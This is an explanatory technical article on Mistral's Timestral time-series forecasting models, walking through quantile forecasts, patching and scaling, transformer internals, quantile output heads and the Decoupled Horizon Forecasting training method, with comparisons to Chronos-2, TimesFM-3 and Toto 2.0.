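# Timestral: Mistral's open-weight time-series forecasting models

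## What Mistral released and what a forecasting model does

Timestral is a family of four forecasting models that Mistral AI, a French company best known for its large language models, released on 15 October 2026. A forecasting model takes past values of a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as a pump's temperature or a city's electricity use, and estimates future values. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reports that the largest model ranks first on the field's three main public benchmarks with about two-thirds as many parameters as the previous leader. The technical report, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), followed on 28 October and describes the models' design and training.

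The models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, subject to a licence. The code for running them is on GitHub. The largest model has 209 million parameters, compared with the billions common in language models, and runs on an ordinary server processor. Mistral has since included Timestral in Forged, its line of specialised industrial models, which also has a model that predicts how a car deforms in a frontal crash.

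### Forecasting a city's electricity demand

Suppose a grid operator wants to forecast a city's electricity demand for each hour of tomorrow and has hourly meter readings from the past three weeks. Those 504 readings are the context, the past values that go into the model. Tomorrow's 24 hours are the horizon, the time steps that the forecast covers. Demand is the target, the series that the model forecasts.

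Other series can help forecast demand, since people heat and cool their homes according to the weather and offices close on public holidays. A series that the model uses to make a forecast but does not itself forecast is called a covariate. The holiday calendar is a known-future covariate, because the operator already has tomorrow's entry. A weather forecast is also known-future, even though it may turn out wrong, because its values for tomorrow exist today. The city's gas consumption is a past-only covariate, because its readings stop at the present, as the demand readings do. A series's role depends on the forecasting task. If the operator also wanted to forecast gas consumption, it would become a second target.

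Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, a paper on a forecasting model from Amazon, put the task in symbols. The context is $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the horizon is $H$ steps long, and the covariates are $x_1, \dots, x_{T+H}$. A point forecast gives one value for each future step. A probabilistic forecast estimates a whole distribution,

$$P(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H} \mid y_1, \dots, y_T,\; x_1, \dots, x_{T+H}).$$

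The target stops at $T$, while the covariates run to $T+H$. For a past-only covariate, the entries after $T$ are missing.

Timestral describes the distribution by its quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile for demand at six o'clock tomorrow evening is 1,090 megawatts, there should be a 90% probability that demand is below that. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain the outcome 80% of the time. A model can give a range that is too narrow and contains the outcome less often than it should, so a fair test has to score the range as well as the median.

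The operator needs a range because shortage and idle capacity rarely cost the same. Suppose a megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt of idle capacity. Adding one more megawatt of reserve then saves nine units if demand exceeds the current capacity, and wastes one unit if it does not. If $p$ is the chance that demand exceeds that capacity, the extra megawatt is worth adding as long as $9p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.1$. The operator should therefore stop adding reserve at the 0.9 quantile. If the operator had only a median forecast and set capacity to match it, the city would run short on about half of all evenings, even if the forecast were good. An operator with different costs would need a different quantile, so it is useful for a forecast to include many of them.

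### Four ways to get a forecast

Seasonal naive forecasting needs no model. It repeats the value from one season earlier, so its forecast for hourly demand at six tomorrow is the demand at six today. With a season of $m$ steps, the forecast for step $T+h$ is $y_{T+h-m}$, and beyond one season the pattern repeats. Setting $m = 24$ copies Friday's demand to Saturday, even though many offices are closed. Setting $m = 168$ copies the previous Saturday instead, but misses any change in the weather during the week. This simple rule captures a surprising amount of what is predictable in human activity, and a useful model should beat it, so benchmarks commonly report a model's error relative to the seasonal naive error. Models don't always beat it, however. In *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* (MASE is an error measure), the developer slabb (2026) found that the largest Timestral did worse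 than "repeat yesterday" when it had only one summer of history as context.

Classical statistical models go a step further and fit a formula to the series. The best known is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). It usually works on the changes from one step to the next, $z_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, and writes each change as a weighted sum of recent changes and of its own recent errors:

$$z_t = c + \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p z_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t.$$

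Fitting means choosing the $\phi$s and $\theta$s that would have predicted this one series best. Seasonal versions add terms for the same hour yesterday. Fitting needs only a reasonable stretch of history, and a statistician can interpret the result. But an operator with a thousand substations has to fit a thousand models, and none of them uses data from the other 999 substations. A substation that opened last week has almost no history to fit. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the Amazon paper, says that classical models capture simple temporal structure well but struggle to exploit large datasets or to model many related variables together.

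A neural network trained on all thousand substations at once avoids part of this problem. PatchTST, a typical example from 2023, cuts each series into short stretches and learns one set of parameters for the whole dataset, so a pattern common to many substations can improve the forecast for each of them. It can also represent nonlinear patterns, such as demand that rises in both very cold and very hot weather. But it needs a sizeable dataset, hardware to train on, and somebody to tune it. A PatchTST trained on electricity also has to be retrained before it is useful for forecasting hospital admissions.

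The developer of a time-series foundation model does the training instead of the user. Mistral, Amazon or Google trains one model on a very large and varied collection of series, and users apply it to data it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The operator supplies the context and any covariates, runs the model once, and gets quantiles back. The parameters don't change, so whatever the model infers about this particular city comes from the context. That makes the approach attractive for the substation that opened last week, though slabb's test suggests that a short context limits foundation models too.

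On average, a pretrained model seems to forecast better than models fitted to each task's own data. Ansari and colleagues ran Chronos-2 zero-shot on the 100 tasks of a benchmark called fev-bench and compared it with models that could be fitted this way. They report skill scores, the percentage by which a model's error falls below the seasonal naive error. Chronos-2 scored 11.8 percentage points above the best task-specific model on single-value forecasts and 15.1 points above the best on probabilistic forecasts. End to end, it was also about 50 times faster than the best task-specific point forecaster and 1,000 times faster than the best probabilistic one, though these timings presumably include training the task-specific models. Several of the people who built Chronos-2 also built fev-bench, so results from other benchmarks would be useful. An operator also can't tell from an average over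 100 tasks which method will be more accurate on a particular series.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested three foundation models, including Chronos-2, on steady trends, plain cycles, and a covariate that moves shortly before the target does. These patterns are so simple that a near-perfect forecast should be trivial, but the models often forecast them poorly. An ARIMA user can inspect the formula to see whether it contains a trend, but nobody can inspect a hundred million parameters that way. Users of foundation models therefore have to find such gaps by testing.

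### Transformers and attention

Timestral is a transformer, the neural-network design that also underlies large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token stands for a piece of text; here it is a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for a run of consecutive readings. Each layer of the network updates every token by mixing in material from other tokens, and attention is the calculation that sets the proportions. From each token $i$ the layer computes three further vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of the token under update with the key of every other token, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

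$$\text{update}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the token for next Monday has a query that matches the key of last Monday, then a good deal of last Monday flows into it. No programmer writes in the weekly cycle. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until matches of this kind lower the forecasting error.

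Token A "attends to" token B when B's value can enter A's update. Designers can block any pair with a mask, which sets the pair's weight $a_{ij}$ to zero. The most common is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It matters most in training, when the data include the hours the model is supposed to forecast. Without a mask, the forecast for Tuesday could draw on Tuesday's actual demand, and the model would learn to copy it.

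Preventing A from attending to C does not always keep C's content from reaching A. If A attends to B and B attends to C, one layer can carry C's content into B and the next can carry it into A. Petralia and colleagues had to block a route like this in Timestral, where a known-future covariate could otherwise have picked up future values of the target and passed them into the forecast.

### From the first TimesFM to TimesFM-3

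Researchers first tried to adapt existing language models to forecasting. Timestral follows a later approach that began in 2024 with Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, which use the architecture of language models but were trained on time series.

The first Chronos worked much like a language model. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), it scaled each series and rounded the values to a fixed set of levels, which served as its vocabulary. It learned to predict the next level in the series. To forecast, it drew a value at random according to the predicted probabilities, appended it to the series, and repeated the process until it reached the end of the horizon. Each run gave one possible future, so estimating a range required many runs. A hundred forecasts of the next 24 hourly values, for example, required 2,400 draws. TimesFM instead turned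 whole stretches of a series into tokens, without rounding the values to a vocabulary, and applied a causal mask to them, an approach that later models followed.

Later models largely moved from sampling to predicting quantiles directly, which takes far less computation. However, quantiles for separate hours can't be added to get the same quantile for the day, whereas adding up the hours of a sampled forecast gives a possible daily total. The sum of 24 hourly 0.9 quantiles will usually be higher than the 0.9 quantile of the day's total, because demand seldom runs high in every hour at once.

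The larger limitation was that most of these models handled one series at a time. When Ansari and colleagues introduced Chronos-2 in October 2025, they compared it with nine other pretrained models. Five of them, including TimesFM-2.5, then Google's current version, accepted neither covariates nor several targets together. Moirai 1.0 had supported both, but Moirai 2.0 dropped them, perhaps reasonably, since earlier attempts at joint forecasting had mostly gained little over forecasting each series alone. Chronos-2 applies attention along time within each series. It also applies attention across related series at the same point in time, so it can use temperature to forecast demand. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ansari and colleagues reported that turning off attention across series lowered the skill score by 4.1 points on fev-bench, where 68 of the 100 tasks involve more than one series.

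Two more forecasting releases preceded Timestral in 2026. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, published Toto 2.0 in five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and declared in the title that forecasting had entered its "scaling era". On 31 August, Google released the model described in Google Research's *TimesFM-3*. It forecasts several series jointly in a single pass through the network. By mid-September, it ranked first among the zero-shot models compared in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), on both benchmarks covered. TimesFM-3 has 331 million parameters. The largest Toto has more than seven times as many but ranked lower, so size alone evidently did not determine the order of the leading models. Mistral released Timestral a little over six weeks after TimesFM-3 came out.

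## How a series becomes a forecast inside Timestral

Suppose the grid operator now wants tomorrow's load at a single substation, where a meter has logged a reading every 15 minutes for about three weeks. The context is 2,048 readings long and the horizon is 96 steps. Petralia and colleagues timed the models on a task of the same size. The rest of this section traces the example through the largest model, which has 209 million parameters.

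### Cutting the series into patches

Timestral divides a series into patches of 32 consecutive readings and represents each patch as one token. The 2,048 readings make 64 patches of eight hours each, and tomorrow takes up three more. Patching saves a great deal of computation because attention compares tokens in pairs. An unmasked layer would compare about 4.2 million pairs if each reading had its own token, but it compares 4,096 with 64 tokens.

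However, attention can only pick out whole patches. It can draw on last Monday evening but not on the 18:15 reading alone, so the patch's token has to carry any finer detail. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), which describes a forecasting model with similar patches, mentions a possible loss of detail at the boundaries between them. The sampling interval also affects how well patches line up with the calendar. In 15-minute data, a day is exactly three patches and a week is 21, so six in the evening always falls at the same place within its patch. In hourly data, a patch covers a day and a third, so the evening peak falls at a different place within its patch from one day to the next.

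In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained models with different patch sizes on the same data and tested them on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. When tokens could attend in both directions, smaller patches were consistently better. Among sizes from 8 to 64, a patch of 8 gave the lowest error on single-value forecasts in 57 tasks, although going from 16 to 8 doubled the compute needed for training for a fairly modest gain. When a causal mask restricted attention to the past, a patch of 64 did best overall, and 128 did best at medium and long horizons.

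Neither result applies directly to Timestral, which reads its context causally but forecasts at separate tokens, as the bidirectional models do. The causal models in the study also had to feed each forecast patch back in before forecasting the next, so larger patches meant fewer rounds. Timestral doesn't get this benefit from larger patches because it forecasts all three patches of tomorrow at once. Petralia and colleagues published no comparison of patch sizes, but Datadog's researchers also chose 32. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) halved their earlier patch size of 64 to capture finer detail, and accepted longer attention computations in return.

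### Putting every series on a common scale

A substation's load might hover around 100 megawatts while requests to a website run into the millions, and one set of parameters has to handle both. Timestral therefore rescales the readings before they enter the network. For patch $i$ it takes the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of every observed reading from the start of the context to the end of that patch. Each reading $x_t$ in the patch then becomes

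$$\tilde{x}_t = \operatorname{asinh}\!\left(\frac{x_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \operatorname{asinh}(z) = \ln\!\left(z + \sqrt{z^2 + 1}\right).$$

Timestral applies the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh) to each reading's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, which keeps a few outliers from dominating the training error. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 101 is 0.1 deviations above the mean, and asinh leaves that almost unchanged. A reading of 130 goes from 3 to about 1.82, and a spike to 400 goes from 30 to 4.09, so the spike ends up a little over twice as far from the mean as the reading of 130 instead of ten times as far. The function is nearly a straight line close to zero and behaves like a logarithm further out, but unlike a logarithm it is also defined for zero and negative numbers. Chronos-2 uses the same step, which Ansari and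 colleagues took from econometrics and energy-price forecasting, where extreme values are common.

It comes after the standardisation, so it doesn't undo everything a spike does. If 2,047 readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, adding one faulty reading of 1,100 raises the standard deviation to about 24. An ordinary reading of 110 then standardises to about 0.4 instead of 1. From that patch onwards, everyday variation is flatter in the network's input.

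The mean is taken only up to the end of each patch because, in training, the model forecasts from many points within one long series. A mean over the whole series would be steadier, but it would leak information about later values into earlier patches. If load doubles in the last week, for example, the overall mean rises and the early patches all look low. A network could learn to read "low" as a sign of growth ahead, but that sign would vanish in live use, where the whole context is in the past and its mean includes no future values.

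Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, tested this with a 300-million-parameter transformer. Whole-series statistics produced the lowest training error, as expected from a leak, but not the best forecasts. Causal statistics followed by asinh, Timestral's combination, did best overall with contexts of 256 and 512 steps. However, its lead over a method that takes its statistics from only the first few patches was not statistically significant, and at 128 steps that method did better. Asinh improved results with causal statistics but worsened them with first-patch statistics, so asinh and causal statistics seem to work well together. All of these contexts are much shorter than the substation's.

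Causal statistics can cause jumps between patches, as Vilhes and colleagues note. The same 130 megawatts can be scaled to 3 in one patch and to 1 in a later patch if the mean has risen to 110 and the deviation to 20. The effect is clearest in a steady trend. When a series climbs in a straight line, its latest reading is always about $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ deviations above the running mean, regardless of the line's slope or length. Conveniently, the network therefore receives similar inputs for all such lines. But after 2,048 steps, the series climbs only 0.05 deviations across one patch, so a small error in the network's output can be as large as that climb.

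### From 32 readings to one token

A patch enters the network as 64 numbers: 32 rescaled readings and 32 flags that mark which readings are missing. Timestral fills the gaps with zeros, but zero on the new scale means "exactly average", so the flags are needed to distinguish a gap from an average reading. A true reading of zero megawatts is 10 deviations below the mean and comes out at about −3. The network therefore receives different inputs for a meter that stopped reporting, a substation that lost its load, and a quarter of an hour of average load. Timestral also leaves missing readings out when it calculates the mean and the deviation.

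Flags also help when the context's length isn't a multiple of the patch size. Chronos-2 and the models of Yehya and colleagues pad the start of the series with zeros until it is, and the flags mark the padding as empty. Yehya and colleagues also cut off the surplus steps of the last forecast patch.

A small network then converts the 64 numbers into a token, which in the largest model is a vector of 768 numbers. The network has two layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them, plus a shortcut that carries the input around them. Older designs often used a single linear layer, which can only compute weighted sums. If a weighted sum gives +1 for a sudden rise, it must give −1 for an equal fall, so detecting jumps in either direction with a single output requires a nonlinear function. The token is longer than its input, so this step need not discard any information.

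### Inside a transformer block

The 64 context tokens, and three prediction tokens that stand for the patches of tomorrow, now pass through 24 transformer blocks in turn. Each block makes two additions to every token $x_i$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_o\Big[\operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g \hat{x}_i) \odot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big],$$

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_3\Big[\operatorname{swish}(W_1 \hat{x}_i) \odot W_2 \hat{x}_i\Big].$$

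Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the token after a step that brings its numbers to a standard overall size, which keeps training stable through many blocks. The $W$s are matrices of trained parameters, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Every fourth block also has attention across related series, which has nothing to do when there is only one.)

The first addition is attention over time, in which a token collects information from earlier patches. The sum is the same as in any transformer, and the sigmoid in front of it is a gate. A sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gate can pass each entry of the collected information in full, in part or hardly at all. Attention weights always add up to one, so without the gate a token would have to take in something even when no earlier patch is relevant.

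Attention by itself takes no notice of order. If somebody shuffled the earlier patches, a token would collect the same mixture. Timestral supplies the order through rotary position embeddings, which turn the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. Take one pair of entries from a query at position $i$ and the matching pair from a key at position $j$, and let $\theta$ be the angle per position. Their contribution to the match is

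$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha + (i-j)\,\theta\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two pairs before turning. Only the distance $i-j$ appears, never the positions themselves. An attention layer can therefore learn something like "favour the patch 21 places back", which in this series is the same eight hours one week earlier, and the rule applies equally well anywhere in the series. Different pairs turn at different speeds, some suited to short distances and some to long ones. Timestral turns only half the entries of each query and key. The other half match on content alone, so a patch with an unusual shape can find a similar one at any distance.

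The second addition is the feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. It computes two sets of 2,048 numbers from the token, passes one set through the swish function (a number times its own sigmoid), multiplies the two sets together and reduces the result back to 768 numbers. The feed-forward layers are larger than the attention layers. With three matrices of 768 by 2,048 in each of 24 blocks, they have about 113 million parameters, more than half of the model's total.

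### Forecasting without a calendar

Timestral's network receives rescaled values, missing-value flags and the order of the patches. The input doesn't specify that the readings are 15 minutes apart, that the last one was on a Thursday, or that it is winter. The model has to infer everything else about timing from the context, including that the series repeats roughly every 96 steps, that two days in every seven are lower, and where in that cycle the forecast begins. Three weeks of readings contain three weekends, which is probably enough for an office district. Two series with the same numbers get the same forecast, even if one is hourly and the other monthly.

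Leaving the labels out is reasonable because a model that never relied on them isn't affected when they are missing or false. *MOMENT* (2024), which introduced an earlier family of time-series models, omitted the sampling interval because such information is often unavailable outside forecasting datasets. Unlike Timestral, Chronos-2 attaches a time index to every reading, but the index gives only the reading's position relative to the start of the forecast, not its date.

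Without dates, though, the forecast can miss changes that depend on the calendar. Three weeks of load data don't show that next Monday is a public holiday. If the meter logs in universal time and the clocks go forward, the morning peak arrives four steps early, and nothing in the input indicates the shift until the new readings come in. A longer context can't always make up for the missing date. A year of 15-minute data is 35,040 steps, slightly more than the 32,768 in the longest context that Petralia and colleagues used in training, so at this resolution the model can't compare tomorrow with the same day last year. The operator can address this by supplying calendar information as a covariate. Mistral gives the day of the week as an example of a covariate that Timestral accepts.

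### From output to quantiles

After the last block, the three prediction tokens go to the output head, another small two-layer network. It turns each token into 672 numbers, 21 quantiles for each of 32 steps. The quantile levels are 0.01, 0.05 to 0.95 in increments of 0.05, and 0.99. Chronos-2 uses the same 21 levels, and Ansari and colleagues included the two extremes for rare events and risk-sensitive decisions. Toto 2.0 only covers levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so getting its 0.95 quantile would require extrapolation.

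A head that predicted 21 separate numbers could contradict itself. It might put the 0.9 quantile at 120 megawatts and the 0.95 quantile at 118, which is impossible, since load can't be below 118 more often than it is below 120. Khwaja and colleagues deal with such crossings by sorting Toto's quantiles after the model has produced them. Timestral's head cannot produce them at all. It predicts the median directly and reaches the other quantiles by steps outward, each of which has to be positive. To make a step positive, the head passes the raw output $s$ through the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^s)$, which is above zero for any $s$. The quantile $k$ steps above the median $m$ is then

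$$\hat{q}_k = m + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln\!\left(1 + e^{s_j}\right),$$

and those below the median subtract their steps in the same way.

This example reduces the head to five quantiles to show the arithmetic. The last column converts the results to megawatts, again with a mean of 100 and a deviation of 10.

| Level | Raw output | Step | Quantile, rescaled | Quantile, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
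| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.474 | 0.213 | 102.1 |
| 0.25 | −1.0 | −0.313 | 0.687 | 107.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | none | 1.000 | 111.8 |
| 0.75 | −1.0 | +0.313 | 1.313 | 117.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0 | +0.693 | 2.006 | 136.5 |

The raw outputs are in no particular order and some are negative, but the quantiles increase from top to bottom. The quantiles can still be inaccurate even though they are in order.

### Back to the original scale

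To get megawatts, Timestral reverses the rescaling. It applies the hyperbolic sine, multiplies by the deviation and adds the mean:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma \sinh(\hat{q}).$$

The median of 1.0 becomes $100 + 10 \times 1.175 = 111.8$. Because this function always rises, it keeps the quantiles in order and valid. If load has a 95% chance of falling below a point on one scale, it has the same chance of falling below the matching point on the other. The conversion would not preserve an average in this way, so quantiles work well with asinh.

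Converting the forecast back to megawatts stretches the tails. In the table, the quantiles on either side of the median are both 0.313 away from it in rescaled units, but after conversion the upper one is 5.5 megawatts away and the lower one 4.3. The stretching is severe further out, where a rescaled quantile of 4.0 corresponds to 373 megawatts and one of 4.5 to 550. A modest error in an extreme quantile can therefore become a very large one in megawatts. The compression that protects the network from spikes in the context also makes its forecasts of new spikes more sensitive to small errors.

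Timestral also needs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for patches that lie in the future. For the first eight hours of tomorrow, it uses the statistics of the 2,048 known readings. The statistics for the next eight hours should include the first eight, which haven't happened yet, so Timestral fills in their predicted medians. It does the same for the last patch. The network still runs only once for all three patches, and only the conversion has to be done in order. Petralia and colleagues put the training targets on the same scale so that training matches live use.

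This hardly matters for the substation, where the mean moves from 100 to about 100.2 if the first patch's medians average 112. With a context of only 64 readings, though, predicted values would make up a third of the numbers used to calculate the second patch's scale and half of those used for the third's, so an error in the first patch would carry over into both.

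## Forecasting many steps ahead in one pass

The forecast for the substation took three prediction tokens and a single run of the network. To forecast this way, the model has to be trained for data that stop at any point and for horizons of many lengths. Each training exercise has a starting point, which is the last patch the forecast may use, and a distance, which is the number of patches from there to the target. Petralia and colleagues pretrained Timestral on sequences of 8,192 steps, or 256 patches. With distances of up to 32 patches, one such sequence contains 7,664 different exercises. Training methods differ in how many of these exercises they cover in one pass through the network, and in how much of the data they hide to do so.

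### Feeding forecasts back in

The simplest method trains a causal model to predict only one patch ahead. The model reads the whole sequence and makes a prediction at each patch's token. The token for patch 9 contains no information from patch 10, so one pass gives a fair forecast from each of 255 starting points.

In autoregressive forecasting, a model predicts further ahead by adding its forecast to the context and running again, so the number of passes grows with the horizon. *One Patch, Three Roles* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 96-point forecast, which takes four passes at 24 points per pass and two at 48. Datadog's first Toto model needed up to 16 passes to forecast 1,024 steps.

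Errors can also build up, because from the second pass onwards the model treats its own forecast as observed data. If the first patch is 5 megawatts too high, the next forecast starts from that level and adds its own error. Training on real readings doesn't teach the model to recover from its own forecast errors.

*Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Lee and Song, 2026) compared forecasting in one pass with forecasting in smaller portions, each fed back to the model as input for the next. The test ran Chronos-2, with its parameters unchanged, on the 100 tasks of fev-bench. No fixed portion size beat the single pass, and forecasting one patch at a time was significantly worse. The test somewhat favours the single pass, because Chronos-2 was trained to forecast that way.

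Feedback did help on some series. When Kim and colleagues used the actual outcomes to choose a schedule for each forecast, the error was 3.25% lower than with a single pass, and 9.13% lower on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons. Those figures are upper limits, since choosing in hindsight also benefits from luck. When a network chose the schedule in advance, the error fell by only 0.20%.

Reducing the number of passes doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. Li, Huang and their co-authors trained small add-ons to reproduce several rounds of an autoregressive model's forecasts at once. With eight patches per pass, the model ran 5.54 times as fast, but the add-ons had also learned to reproduce its mistakes.

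### Encoding one context at a time

Chronos-2 and Falcon-2.0, another forecasting model, do not feed forecasts back in as input. Instead, they place tokens for the future patches after the context. These tokens contain no future target values. All tokens attend to each other, and the output head turns the future tokens into forecasts, so one pass forecasts every step up to the horizon.

The drawback of attention in both directions is that each forecast starting point needs its own training pass. The token for patch 3, for example, includes information from patch 9. That is harmless if the forecast starts after patch 9, but the same token can't be used to train a forecast of patch 5, because it already includes information from patch 5. With a horizon of 32 patches, a pass therefore covers at most 32 of the 7,664 exercises.

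Hiding several stretches of the series at once doesn't fully solve this. Yehya and colleagues trained their bidirectional model with about 40% of the window hidden, in spans of 128 steps. But a span in the middle has visible readings on both sides, so the model fills a gap there, which is easier than forecasting.

Salesforce gave up a similar design for this reason. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) explains that if Salesforce's earlier bidirectional model hid 15% of its tokens, only those 15% contributed to the training error. A causal model gets a training signal from every token but one.

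Training multi-step forecasts from every point of a series predates these models. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017) attached a forecasting network to each time step of a recurrent network, which reads a series in order and carries a summary forward. *Forking-Sequences* (2025) compared this scheme with training on sampled windows and found that it improved the median error by 23.0% for transformer encoders and by 6.4% to 52.9% for other types of network. The paper attributes this to better convergence in training, so the benefit might shrink with a much longer training run. The result is still a good reason to train on many starting points and forecast distances in the same pass.

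### Hiding patches from a causal model

Contiguous Patch Masking (CPM) gets both from a causal model by hiding runs of patches in its input. If patch 5 is hidden, the forecast of patch 6 can use only patch 4 and earlier, so it is a forecast two patches ahead. A run of $r$ hidden patches gives forecasts up to $r+1$ patches ahead. At inference, the whole horizon consists of hidden patches, and the transformer forecasts them all in one pass.

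CPM first appeared in TiRex, a recurrent forecasting model from 2025, and Khwaja and colleagues adapted it for Toto 2.0. The Forecasting Company's model also uses CPM, and *$t_0$* (2026), the paper that describes the model, lists TimesFM-3 among the other adopters.

*HART* (2026), a paper on another forecasting model, describes how to choose the hidden patches. For each training sequence, the procedure draws a group size and a probability at random, divides the sequence into groups of that size, and hides each group with that probability. Neighbouring hidden groups form longer runs. Toto 2.0 uses groups of up to 16 patches and probabilities of up to 0.4, compared with 5 and 0.25 in TiRex. Because the probability is drawn evenly between zero and its maximum, about a fifth of the patches are hidden on average in Toto and an eighth in TiRex. Forecasts at both visible and hidden positions count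 towards the training error, so none are lost.

CPM loses context because a patch hidden to make one forecast harder stays hidden for every later forecast in the sequence. Petralia and colleagues illustrate this with seven patches, numbered 0 to 6, of which CPM hides 2, 4 and 5. The forecast of patch 3 is then two patches ahead, and those of patches 4, 5 and 6 are one, two and three ahead. But the last three forecasts can use only patches 0, 1 and 3.

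If these are the substation's eight-hour patches and patch 0 starts at midnight, patch 5 runs from 4 p.m. to midnight on the second day. The only earlier evening is in patch 2, which is hidden, so the model has to forecast an evening peak without a previous evening to go by. This would be unusual in a full training sequence, which has about 85 evenings. In a sequence that long, hiding patches probably does more harm when the useful information occurs only once, such as the previous public holiday or a sudden change in level.

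### Separate tokens for the context and the forecast

During training, Timestral's method, Decoupled Horizon Forecasting (DHF), assigns two tokens to every patch except the first. The context token $v_i$ holds the actual readings of patch $i$. The prediction token $p_i$ holds no readings and marks where the model must forecast that patch. All prediction tokens start as the same learned vector and differ only in position.

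Training divides the sequence into consecutive forecast blocks of random length. For a block that covers patches $b$ to $b+k-1$, the attention rules are

$$v_i \text{ attends to } v_0, \dots, v_i,$$

$$p_j \text{ attends to } v_0, \dots, v_{b-1} \text{ and } p_b, \dots, p_j.$$

Context tokens never attend to prediction tokens, and prediction tokens never attend to those of another block. In the seven-patch example, the blocks [1], [2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] give the same distances as CPM:

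| Patch to forecast | Distance | Observed patches, CPM | Observed patches, DHF | Prediction tokens, DHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $p_1$ |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | $p_2$ |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | $p_2, p_3$ |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | $p_4$ |
| 5 | 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | $p_4, p_5$ |
| 6 | 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | $p_4, p_5, p_6$ |

The two methods differ only in the last three rows, where DHF keeps patch 2. The model still has to forecast patch 3 without patch 2, because the block [2, 3] starts before patch 2. It can use the readings of both patches when it forecasts the next block.

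Future readings cannot leak in indirectly. The prediction token $p_3$ can attend to $v_0$, $v_1$ and $p_2$, none of which contains information from after patch 1. Context tokens do not attend to prediction tokens, so their representations are the same however training divides the sequence. The network computes them once and reuses them for every block.

A prediction token attends only to its own position and earlier ones, so for a series without covariates, tomorrow's forecast is the same whether the operator asks for one day or ten. In a bidirectional model, the tokens for later days can influence tomorrow's forecast.

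### Three advantages and a doubled sequence

Petralia and colleagues give three advantages of DHF over CPM. The first is that they can choose how often to train each distance without affecting the context. A single forecast 32 patches ahead requires hiding 31 patches under CPM, which is 12% of a pretraining sequence, but only requires a longer block under DHF.

Longer blocks still cost something, because each patch belongs to only one block. If $K$ is the random block length, the share of forecasts at distance $d$ is

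$$\frac{P(K \geq d)}{E[K]}.$$

If all block lengths from 1 to 32 patches were equally likely, a distance of one would occur 32 times as often as a distance of 32, and a pretraining sequence would have about 15 starting points. If every block had 32 patches, all distances would be equally common, but the sequence would have only about eight starting points. Petralia and colleagues don't report which distribution of block lengths they used.

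The second advantage is that the model trains on more realistic missing data. Real gaps rarely begin and end at patch boundaries. Timestral's training can hide stretches of any length at any time step, regardless of the forecast blocks, and still score the model on the hidden values.

The third is that the network receives different inputs for a gap in the data and a patch to be forecast. CPM represents both the same way. It also hides patches at random, so a model trained with it is unlikely to learn to treat a gap as informative. But a gap can be informative, for instance when a meter stops reporting because its substation has lost power. The distinction may matter less for ordinary gaps, since forecasting after a missing patch is much like forecasting one patch further ahead.

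In return, training processes almost twice as many tokens. A pretraining sequence has 511 tokens (256 context and 255 prediction), while CPM would need 256. The number of attention pairs also roughly doubles, from 32,896 to 65,791, wherever the blocks begin and end. This is because a prediction token for patch $j$ attends to $b$ context tokens and $j-b+1$ prediction tokens, for a total of $j+1$, the same number as the context token $v_j$ attends to. If the software also computed the masked pairs, the total would be about four times the original.

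This extra cost applies only to training, because a live forecast needs just one block after the context.

### Beyond 1,024 steps

The longest block in training has 32 patches, so Timestral can forecast up to 1,024 steps in one pass. That is ten days and 16 hours of 15-minute readings, or almost 43 days of hourly ones. Up to this limit, training compares the predicted quantiles at each step directly with the actual value, so the model can learn how much to widen the spread between them as it forecasts further ahead.

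For horizons longer than 1,024 steps, Timestral forecasts the first 1,024, adds the predicted medians to the context as if they were readings, and then forecasts the next block. Thirty days of 15-minute data are 2,880 steps, or 90 patches, so forecasting them takes three passes, compared with 90 for a model that forecasts one patch at a time.

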